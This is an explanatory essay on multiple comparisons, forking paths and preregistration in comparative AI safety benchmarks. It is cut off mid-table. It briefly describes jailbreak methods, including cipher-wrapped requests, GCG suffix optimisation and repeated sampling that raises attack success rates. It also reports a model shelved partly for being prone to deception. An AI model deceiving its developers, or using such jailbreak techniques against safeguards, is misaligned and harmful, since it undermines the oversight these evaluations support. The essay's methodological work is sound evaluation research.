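# Forking paths and multiple comparisons in comparative AI safety evaluations

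## What a comparative safety evaluation is and how its conclusions go wrong

A comparative AI safety evaluation gives several AI models the same prompts, scores the responses for harm, and reports which model or safeguard is safest. Most such evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, which *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likens to a standardised test. The conclusions can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. An evaluation with hundreds of comparisons will turn up some large differences by chance, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. An analyst who decides the details of scoring and analysis after seeing the results makes such chance findings more likely. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) gave this second problem its name.

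Decisions depend on these results. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) write in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that benchmark scores shape pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards, and Grey and Segerie describe "evaluation gates" that a model must pass before its developer continues. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than previous models.

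### From prompts to a ranking

HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, is a typical starting point. The prompts fall into seven harm categories. In the version that Stewart and colleagues analysed, the categories range from 22 prompts on general harm and 25 on harassment to 67 on cybercrime and 100 on copyright. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, gives each model the prompts and passes the responses to a judge, a language model instructed to label responses as harmful or safe. Its two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each grade every response on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages the two grades.

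Other evaluations ask the judge for a label instead of a grade. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the judge chooses from three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The harmful-response rate is the share of all responses that are harmful.

A grid is a table of such rates, with models and methods along one side and harm categories along the other. Each entry is a cell. "Method" here means any safety measure, attack or way of running the model whose effect the evaluators want to compare. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a small grid covering three versions of the model Mistral-Large, labelled Helpful, VA and SA, and six of the HarmBench categories. The Helpful version complied with 43.3% of 67 cybercrime requests and with one of 25 harassment requests (4.0%).

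Averaging across the cells gives each model one number, and sorting the numbers gives a ranking. HELM Safety averages twice, first over the HarmBench prompts and then over HarmBench and four other benchmarks. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) ranks four models by the share of their responses labelled unsafe. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is best at 11.06%, MiniMax-M2.5 is second at 12.91%, and Kimi-K2.5 is last at 28.43%. First and last are 17 percentage points apart, and first and second are less than two apart, but the ranking shows only their order. Benchmark papers seldom help readers judge whether such gaps are meaningful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

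### A grid of 126 cells

A hypothetical evaluation tests six models, A to F, with 50 prompts in each of seven harm categories. It runs every prompt under three methods: the model as shipped, with an added safety instruction, and under a jailbreak, a wrapper of text designed to get past refusals. That makes 6 × 3 × 7 = 126 cells and 6,300 responses. Scoring one response differently changes a cell's rate by two percentage points.

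Suppose that on cybercrime, under the jailbreak, model A gives 4 harmful responses out of 50 (8%) and model B gives 13 (26%). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.031. This is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same underlying rate of harmful responses. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the models are equally safe. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, and using this threshold is called "testing at the 5% level".

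A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the evaluation, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. For the 18-point gap between A and B, the interval runs from about 4 to about 32 points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that the model Airavata-7B has a harmful compliance rate of 8.67%, plus or minus 3.90 points, on the XSTest benchmark, so the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 5% to about 13%.

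Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs. If one judge ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F and another ranks them B, A, C, D, F, E, the judges agree on 13 pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (13 - 2)/15, or 0.73. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

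### Many tests, some of them lucky

Comparing every pair of models within each method and each category takes 15 × 3 × 7 = 315 tests. If no model differed from any other in any category, the expected number of false positives would be the number of tests multiplied by the significance level, or 315 × 0.05 = 15.75. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) illustrates this rule with 60 tests and three false discoveries. The average here would be somewhat lower than 15.75 because exact tests on counts this small produce false positives less than 5% of the time.

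False positives also tend to cluster. Within each category and method, every model is in five comparisons, so an unlucky batch of responses from model B on cybercrime can make B look worse than all five of its rivals. To a reader, these results look like five separate confirmations, even though they all come from the same unlucky batch.

This can happen even when the analyst is honest. A script can run all 315 tests and write every result into an appendix, but the person writing the summary will naturally mention the differences that stand out, such as B's 26% against A's 8%. The p-value of 0.031 would be a fair measure of surprise if this were a single comparison chosen in advance. For one of the most striking results out of 315, it is about what chance alone would produce.

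The number of tests matters less when the p-values are very small. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* has a results grid involving 18 pairwise tests, three for each of six categories, and notes that the p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. If there were no real differences, 18 tests would give an average of 0.9 false positives at the 5% level, but only 0.018 with p below 0.001. The Helpful and VA versions differ by 23 points on chemical and biological harm and by 30 points on cybercrime, both with p below 0.001, so the number of tests does not explain those gaps. A p-value of 0.04 from the same set would deserve little trust. Correction procedures formalize this reasoning: they require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

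### One test that could have been another

Counting tests does not help when an analyst ran only one. Gelman and Loken distinguish four ways of working. Let y be the data, T the statistic from which the analyst computes a p-value, and φ the choices about which data to exclude, how to code them and what to compare.

- T(y) is a single test with no choices left open.
- T(y; φ) is a test with many possible versions, where the analyst fixed φ before seeing the data, ideally in a preregistration, a dated public record of the plan.
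- T(y; φ(y)) is also a single test, but the choices depend on the data. Different data would have led the analyst to a different test.
- T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on is "fishing": the analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly do T(y; φ(y)), a single test chosen in light of the data. When critics point this out, the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply truthfully that they ran only one analysis. That does not make their p-value valid, because it also depends on what they would have done with other data. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme, and other data might have led them to a different test. If so, the reported test's 5% error rate is no longer the error rate of the whole procedure.

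Their most detailed example comes from psychology, where many published findings later failed to replicate. Beall and Tracy reported in 2013 that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. They combined the two colours, but a difference in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility. Durante and colleagues, in a similar study in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the other days. Both teams could defend their choices, but neither had registered them in advance.

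The 126-cell grid has the same kind of forks. Suppose the team wants to know whether model A is safer than model B under the jailbreak across all 350 prompts. The judge has sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Model A gave 35 full and 42 partial answers, and model B gave 56 full and 28 partial answers.

| What counts as harmful | Model A | Model B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
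| Full answers only | 10% | 16% | 0.018 |
| Full and partial answers | 22% | 24% | 0.53 |

Suppose an analyst reads a few dozen partial answers, finds them vague, and decides to count only full answers. The analyst then runs one test and finds that Model A is significantly safer. Another analyst notices a dangerous detail in one partial answer, counts both partial and full answers, and finds no significant difference. Published practice allows either choice. Some of the judge instructions collected in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) ask for a yes-or-no label, while others ask for a rating from 1 to 10. Stewart and colleagues needed pass-or-fail data and counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect grade.

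Suppose A and B are actually equally safe in every category. The analyst looks over the seven category rates under the jailbreak, notices a gap on misinformation, thinks of a good reason for it, and tests only that category. If each category has a 5% chance of a significant gap and the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of the seven has one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. An analyst who always tests the clearest gap therefore runs one test and reports it at the 5% level, but wrongly finds a difference up to 30% of the time.

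Forking paths resemble multiple testing so closely that readers of the original paper have asked how the two differ. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, opens with a letter from Michael Wiebe, an economics student, who would have described one of the paper's examples as a researcher running many regressions and reporting the significant ones. A team that runs 315 tests has 315 p-values it can publish and correct, while the analyst who went straight to misinformation has only one, and readers can't tell from the write-up that six other tests were possible. The standard corrections depend on the number of tests run, which here is one, so they leave the p-value unchanged. The remedies are to settle the analysis choices before seeing the data, or to run the reasonable alternatives and report them all, which is called multiverse analysis.

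Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted that it matters what researchers would have done with different data, though they concede that this sounds paradoxical. They find it implausible when a researcher insists that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data, because the researcher could have registered such a plan, similar studies make different choices, and one scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to many statistical ones. They have sympathy for a researcher who says that the analysis rightly followed the data, since a paper should report what turned up. But the p-value is then no longer valid, because nobody can claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The finding becomes exploratory and needs to be tested on new data.

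They acknowledge that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. *Mind the GAP* (2026) comes close to that situation. It compares six models under three prompt conditions, with 18 planned comparisons and everything else labelled exploratory. The effects run from 21 to 57 percentage points, and 16 of the 18 comparisons survived correction. Only an unusual scoring choice could undo a 57-point difference, whereas one reasonable decision about partial answers can erase a six-point difference like the one in the table above.

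Gelman and Loken came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking" because both suggest intent. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), on Gelman's blog, explains that because of this suggestion, critics who find a flawed analysis may accuse an honest researcher of cheating, and researchers who know they have not cheated may decide that their work is fine.

### A score that measures something else

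Chance causes both of these problems. Using more prompts, fixing the analysis plan in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons all reduce its effect, but they don't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the requirement that a measure represent what matters about the phenomenon.

Suppose the jailbreak in the invented grid hides each request in a cipher, and the weakest model cannot decode it and replies irrelevantly. Some judge instructions in *HarmMetric Eval* require a "safe" label for irrelevant responses. Under such a rule, the weakest model would rank as the safest. Using 5,000 prompts per category instead of 50 would narrow the confidence interval but would not change that ranking.

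Stewart and colleagues checked whether HarmBench scores reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They took the pass-or-fail results of 81 models on 398 prompts, held back a fifth of them, and tested which statistical description best predicted the held-back results. The best description with one underlying ability per model had a log-loss (prediction error, lower is better) of 0.322. A description with three abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and copyright, lowered this to 0.258. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore fail on different things. The average score can still serve as a rough overall ranking, but it cannot support the claim that one model refuses harmful requests more reliably than another.

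Benchmarks don't reliably agree with each other either. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, a rank correlation like Kendall's tau. They found that safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. They acknowledge that the benchmarks may define the concept in different but valid ways, so weak agreement does not prove any one of them invalid. The result for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is harder to defend. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

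## Writing down the claims and the analysis before the results

Most of the evidence on forking paths, and on whether a written plan prevents them, comes from psychology. In the 2010s, psychologists measured how easily flexible analysis produces false findings and how many published findings replicate. Much, but not all, of what they learned applies to AI evaluations.

### How a few choices inflate false positives

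To find evidence for something impossible, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, had students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, then asked for their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The numbers in the first write-up were accurate, but it omitted that the study had used three songs and 34 students, not two songs and 20 students. The researchers had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without a stopping rule, and had collected many other measures, from political orientation to how much the students would enjoy eating at a diner. The write-up also left out the p-value without the adjustment for fathers' ages, which was 0.33.

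They then simulated the effect of such choices. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting from 20 observations in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one analysis gave p < 0.05.

| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% |
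| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice has a counterpart in a safety evaluation. An analyst with two judges can report either one or their average, add prompts when a gap is not quite significant, adjust for response length, or drop a jailbreak that "didn't work". The 60.7% comes from simulated experiments and would differ in an evaluation, but the rate rises for the same reason. A stricter threshold helps only partly. With all four choices open, 21.5% of the simulated samples still gave a result at p < 0.01. Testing repeatedly as results arrive also produces more false positives. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after every new one, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will find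 a false effect 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues rejected a correction for the number of choices because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a finding. They proposed disclosure rules instead, which require researchers to set the stopping rule before collecting data, list every measure and condition, and report results both with and without any excluded observations.

### What happened when psychologists repeated 100 studies

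Simulations can't show how many published findings are wrong. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies that three leading journals published in 2008. Each team picked one key result, usually from the last experiment in the article, asked the original authors to review the protocol, and registered it publicly before collecting data.

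Of the original studies, 97 reported a positive result. If those effects were real and accurately measured, the repetitions had enough participants that about 89 should have reached significance. Only 35 (36%) did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology held up, as did a quarter of those in social psychology.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that many of the replications were unfaithful to the original studies. For example, a study in which Israelis imagined the consequences of military service was repeated with Americans imagining the consequences of a honeymoon. When the original authors had endorsed the new protocol, 59.7% of the replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% when they had not. Gilbert and colleagues concluded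 that the data were consistent with quite high reproducibility.

Some of the replicators replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). The original studies' authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six differences that Gilbert's team gave as examples. Authors who doubted their own finding may also have been less willing to endorse a replication, which would produce the same gap in success rates. Anderson and colleagues thought neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic conclusion was warranted yet.

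*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested the objection on ten of the studies whose original authors had raised concerns. It revised the protocols under expert review and ran both the old and the new versions in several laboratories. The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, against 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies can't settle the matter for all 100, but these were the ones that better protocols were most likely to help.

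Effect sizes have also shrunk in replications outside psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance. Picking out the most striking cells for an evaluation summary introduces the same selection bias.

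### Whether plans changed what researchers published

Preregistration became the favoured remedy. Its strictest form is the registered report. Before the researchers have results, a journal reviews their plan and commits to publishing the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. They think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the format.

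Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples (960 participants on average, compared with 537), but they did not have noticeably fewer significant results or smaller effects. The team concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. The estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit is still possible, and researchers who preregister may differ from those who don't.

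Researchers do not always follow the plans they register. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies had left out at least one registered hypothesis. *Null and Noteworthy*, The Transmitter's newsletter on replication, reported an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published studies had followed their plans completely. According to van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, the discrepancies mainly concern data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria.

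Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that following a preregistered plan is not always feasible or even desirable. The harm comes from failing to disclose a departure, because few readers will compare the preregistration with the article line by line. Evaluators can make that comparison easy by printing the plan and the actual analysis side by side.

### What carries over to model evaluations

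Forking paths also arise in language-model evaluation, where wording adds more of them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes the danger as acute there because most scoring criteria are written in natural language and are therefore easy to reword. An edit that may look like a clarification, such as changing "gives harmful information" to "gives actionable harmful information" in a judge's instructions, can change every rate in a grid. For this reason, the physics team locked its predictions, exact prompts, pass-or-fail criteria and judging scripts before generating any production data.

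Repeating a study is much easier for evaluators. The Open Science Collaboration needed 270 contributors and about three years, whereas an evaluation team can collect another 6,300 responses by running its script again. This makes it practical to confirm a surprising result on new prompts, but it also makes cheating or self-deception easier. A team can run the whole grid privately, look at the results, and then file a preregistration whose date does not reveal the earlier run.

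*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering an analysis for a model that does not yet exist, so that nobody can run it in advance. The team tried its protocol on 14 existing models, then registered the datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. It ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards, and labelled its results on five later models exploratory. Evaluators who must compare models already released can't use this design, but they can keep some prompts unused until the plan is public.

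More prompts reduce random error, but someone wrote or selected the prompts in a benchmark, so they are not a random sample of the harmful requests that people make. If 50 cybercrime prompts mostly ask for malware, a team that adds 5,000 more from the same source will get a precise rate for malware requests but learn little about fraud. A team should therefore state in its plan which prompts the claim covers and how it chose them.

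An outside team also can't repeat an evaluation on a model that its developer has withdrawn or quietly replaced, whereas a psychologist can recruit new students. The physics team recorded the exact version of each model and set its script to stop if a provider returned a different one. Saving every response helps too, because others can then apply a different judge to the same text after the model is no longer available.

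The evaluator may also be the developer. Like psychologists, developers want positive results, but they can also change the thing under test, for instance by training the model on the registered prompts. Outside evaluators can guard against this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and releasing the prompts after the test. A hash doesn't stop a developer from running ten evaluations and publishing only the two that went well. The closest equivalent of a registered report would be to commit publicly, before the first run, to publishing the results whatever they are.

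*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes such plans. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, includes questions about whether a public, timestamped plan existed before the evaluation was built, and whether it stated the intended claims and the criteria for choosing or excluding tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison of scaffolds, the programs around a model that split tasks, add calls or supply tools.

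### From a vague claim to a fixed analysis

A testable claim specifies a quantity and a direction, such as "Under the jailbreak, model A's harmful-response rate over these 350 prompts is lower than model B's." "Model A is safer than model B" is too vague to test. The claim should also state the smallest difference that matters, based on the decision at hand. If a buyer would choose the cheaper model whenever the gap was below five percentage points, that threshold is five points. Without a threshold, a half-point gap in a huge sample can be reported as a "significant" finding, even though nobody should act on it. A claim that two models are equally safe also needs a margin, and an equivalence test to check that the difference lies within it.

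The team then names its primary comparisons, the few that will support the headline claim. All other comparisons are secondary or exploratory, and the write-up should label them that way in both the summary and the appendix.

Fixing the judge in advance is harder, because evaluators can rarely write good judge instructions before they have seen some responses. Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, dealt with a similar problem in machine learning, where researchers can't fully specify a model before training it. They split the registration into two parts. Researchers register the problem and their goals before training, then register the finished model before testing it and note any changes to the first part. Similarly, a safety team can register its claims, tune the judge on pilot prompts that will not appear in the grid, and then register the final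 judge instructions before running the real prompts.

Exclusion rules need the same precision. *IatroBench* (2026) is a preregistered benchmark of clinical omission, meaning help that a model harmfully leaves out of an answer to a medical question. Its first hypothesis was that each of six models would have a median omission score above 0.5. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned nothing at all. The registered plan excluded empty outputs and averaged the scores within each scenario, but the published analysis gave empty outputs a score of 4 and used individual responses. Under the registered rules, five of the six models pass the test and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). There is a case for treating an empty output as an omission, but the choice affects the conclusion about GPT-5.2. The paper reports this in a table of registered and actual analyses, which also discloses that the team added a generic system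 prompt to a design that had none.

The stopping rule can simply fix the number of prompts and the number of responses to each, and rule out adding more after anyone has looked at the rates. A team that wants to check results along the way needs a statistical method designed for that and should name it in the plan.

Finally, the team keeps a dated log of every deviation, with the reason, who had seen which results at the time, and the outcome under both versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows why the timing matters. On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, the paper's team registered a forecast of how the model would behave in real use. It filed an updated plan on 20 April, after making its simulation more realistic, and says that no member inspected the outcomes until the next day. It then found an implementation error in some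 of the registered estimates. The paper presents the corrected analysis and labels its inputs "not outcome-blind". The corrected forecast did slightly better than the baseline on one of two hypotheses and slightly worse on the other. The team was right to correct the error, but a correction made after seeing the outcomes deserves more scrutiny than one made before. Outsiders also have to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the outcomes when it filed the 20 April plan, since the outcomes already existed by then.

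### A plan for the 126-cell grid

Suppose a team is deciding whether to buy model A, and its main worry is users with jailbreaks. The team doesn't need to know whether model C is safer than model E on harassment, so a short plan could replace the 315 tests with five.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Claims | Under the jailbreak, model A has a lower harmful-response rate than B, and likewise than C, D, E and F |
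| Quantity | Difference in harmful-response rate over 350 prompts, 50 from each of seven categories |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Primary tests | Five two-sided Fisher's exact tests at the 5% level, with a correction for five tests |
| Scoring rule | Full and partial answers both count as harmful |
| Judge | One exact model version, with final instructions in the registered file; tuning on pilot prompts only |
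| Prompts | The 350 prompts in a file with a published hash |
| Exclusions | None for content; an empty response counts as safe; after three failed calls a response counts as missing, with results shown for missing as safe and as harmful |
| Stopping rule | One response per prompt, model and method; no extra prompts |
| Exploratory | Single categories, pairs without model A, the other two methods, full answers only |
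| Deviations | Dated log, with results under the original and the changed rule |

If the models did not differ, five tests at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.25 false positives before the correction, compared with 15.75 for the full set.

The plan also settles the earlier dispute over partial answers by counting both full and partial answers as harmful. The harmful-answer rates are then 22% for A and 24% for B, and the registered Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.59. (The earlier figure of 0.53 came from a chi-squared test, which is an approximation.) The team must report that it has not shown A to be safer than B. It also cannot call the two models equally safe, because the 95% interval for the two-point gap runs from about 4 points in B's favour to about 8 in A's, which is beyond the five-point difference that matters. It can mention that A gave fewer full answers, but only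 as an exploratory result.

Some of these choices are debatable. Fisher's test treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test would account for this and would usually be more sensitive. The team could have registered one, but it can't switch after seeing the result of 0.59. Pooling the categories can also hide differences, because model A could be better on harassment and worse on chemical weapons but match the other model overall. A team most concerned about one category should make it primary and give it many more than 50 prompts.

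### Failures that nobody foresaw

Evaluators often object that the most important failures are the ones they didn't think to look for. A team that looked only at its registered tests would miss these failures. Simmons and colleagues heard a similar complaint, that their rules would stop exploratory research. They replied that everyone should explore, but should either report the work as exploratory or follow it with an exact repetition of the analysis that "worked".

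The second option takes evaluators little extra work. Suppose the team reads through the grid and notices the cybercrime gap under the jailbreak, 26% for model B against 8% for model A. It reports the gap as exploratory and registers one new claim, with the same judge and scoring rule. It then gives both models 300 new cybercrime prompts, chosen without looking at how either model responds to them. Rewording the original 50 prompts would not be enough, because any quirk in them that favoured A could survive.

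The team should expect a smaller gap the second time, because it chose the original gap for being large. If the true gap were half the original, with rates of 12.5% and 21.5%, 300 prompts per model would still give a significant result about four times in five. The check takes 600 responses, a tenth of the original grid. The team should run it before either developer replaces its model.

Some discoveries need no second test, such as a model giving one user working instructions for a nerve agent. That response proves the model can do so, and the team should report it at once. A plan applies to claims about rates and comparisons, such as whether model B gives such instructions more often than model A.

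## Making the scores comparable

Even with a registered plan, a team can compare two rates that measure different things. The problem is most common with the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts counted as producing a harmful response. Researchers use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often does not support such claims.

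### What two rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with drug trials. If 65% of patients survived two years on a new treatment and 40% survived three years on the old one, nobody would call the new treatment better, however many patients took part. A comparison of attack success rates likewise needs two quantities that are worth comparing, and accurate measurements of both. In practice, four things must match:

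- The harm concept: both evaluations mean the same thing by a harmful response.
- The prompt population: the prompts stand for the same kinds of request.
- The success rule: each attack or model gets the same number of tries, counted in the same way.
- The judge's errors: the judge misses harm, and raises false alarms, about equally often on both sides.

Many published prompts fail to represent harmful requests, so a high success rate on them is poor evidence of danger. One large study of jailbreaks used 160 "harmful" prompts, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded with no attack, depending on the model. Some of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine.

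Comparing harm categories is riskier than comparing models. In the 126-cell grid, models A and B answer the same 50 cybercrime prompts, so neither gets an easier test. But model A's cybercrime and harassment rates come from different prompts, and nobody has checked that the two sets are equally hard to refuse. A higher cybercrime rate may only mean that the cybercrime prompts were subtler.

### One try against fifty

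Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success on each try, for every prompt, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One evaluator can therefore correctly report 2% and another 64% for the same attack on the same model.

The average alone is not enough to convert one figure into the other. If the attack always worked on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest, 50 tries would still give 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 chat models repeatedly on 100 prompts. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Many prompts that had almost no chance of success at lower temperatures had a small chance per try at higher ones, and that adds up to a large chance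 over many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. It reported a success rate of 89% for the paper's own attack, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, an established attack that optimises a string of text added to the prompt. The new attack's score used the best of 392 responses to each prompt, whereas GCG's used only one. In a separate test, they sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature and reached 83%. The best jailbreak in the 160-prompt study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new attack should have to do better than repeating plain requests.

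Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still be marked as failing on about 40% of prompts after 50 tries each. Real attackers retry, so the failure rate over many tries can be the right one to report. The evaluator should choose the number of tries to fit the threat, give every model and attack the same number, and check the flagged responses by hand.

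### The choices behind a score

Eight choices come up in almost every safety evaluation, and careful teams make them differently.

| Choice | Versions a careful team might use |
|---|---|
| Prompt set | All 400 HarmBench prompts, or only those outside copyright |
| Response format | Free text, or a pick from listed answers |
| Sampling settings | One response at temperature 0, or several at the temperature users get |
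| Provider | The developer's own service, or another company that hosts the model |
| Refusal rule | A stock refusal phrase is enough, or the judge reads the whole response |
| Judge model | A general-purpose model, or one trained to detect harm |
| Judge wording | Assess each claim separately, or the response as a whole |
| Ambiguous labels | Count as safe, as harmful or as half, or leave out |

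Two versions of each would already make 256 specifications, or complete sets of choices, before anyone chooses a statistical test.

Some of the largest effects come from settings that papers barely mention. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of the template that marks chat turns, the filter on permitted characters and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

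The company hosting a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on a 198-question science test under different prompts and temperatures, a range that chance could explain. The choice of host had a bigger effect. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors or cut answers short, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI counted errors as failures in this experiment instead of rerunning them as it usually does, which exaggerates the differences between hosts.

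The most extreme figures come from Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, who audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and 48,662 questions. They found that a single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 points:

- One benchmark stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so it never got to an answer. Letting it finish added 85.9 points.
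- Another allowed five tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, but GPT-5.4's host required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The model scored 0.3%, from letters that happened to match in the error messages. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.
- A third left unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%.

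These are mostly bugs, such as computing a score from error messages, and the first two each affected one model out of ten. But when Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks through one standard pipeline, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The standard pipeline also involves choices, as they acknowledge, so the new rankings are not necessarily the true ones.

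The benchmarks in that audit measure knowledge and skill, so a broken pipeline usually makes a model look worse. In a safety evaluation that counts empty responses as safe, the same faults make a model look safer, as happened with the earlier model that could not decode a cipher. Evaluators should report the number of empty, cut-off and failed responses for every model, and read a sample of them before looking at the rates.

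Refusal rules can reverse a comparison even without a bug. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study that scored the same attack with a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge. The rule-based judge scored the attack as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes Haiku the safer model. With the ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which makes Sonnet safer.

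### Twelve wordings of one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied only the judge's instructions. Six models answered the 400 HarmBench prompts once each, at temperature 0. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, labelled the responses under 12 sets of instructions. Each set asked the judge to assess a response either claim by claim or as a whole, and did so either with or without an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 sets defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The experiment produced 28,812 judgments, and Zhang excluded the 4.6% that the scoring program could not read.

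| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest |
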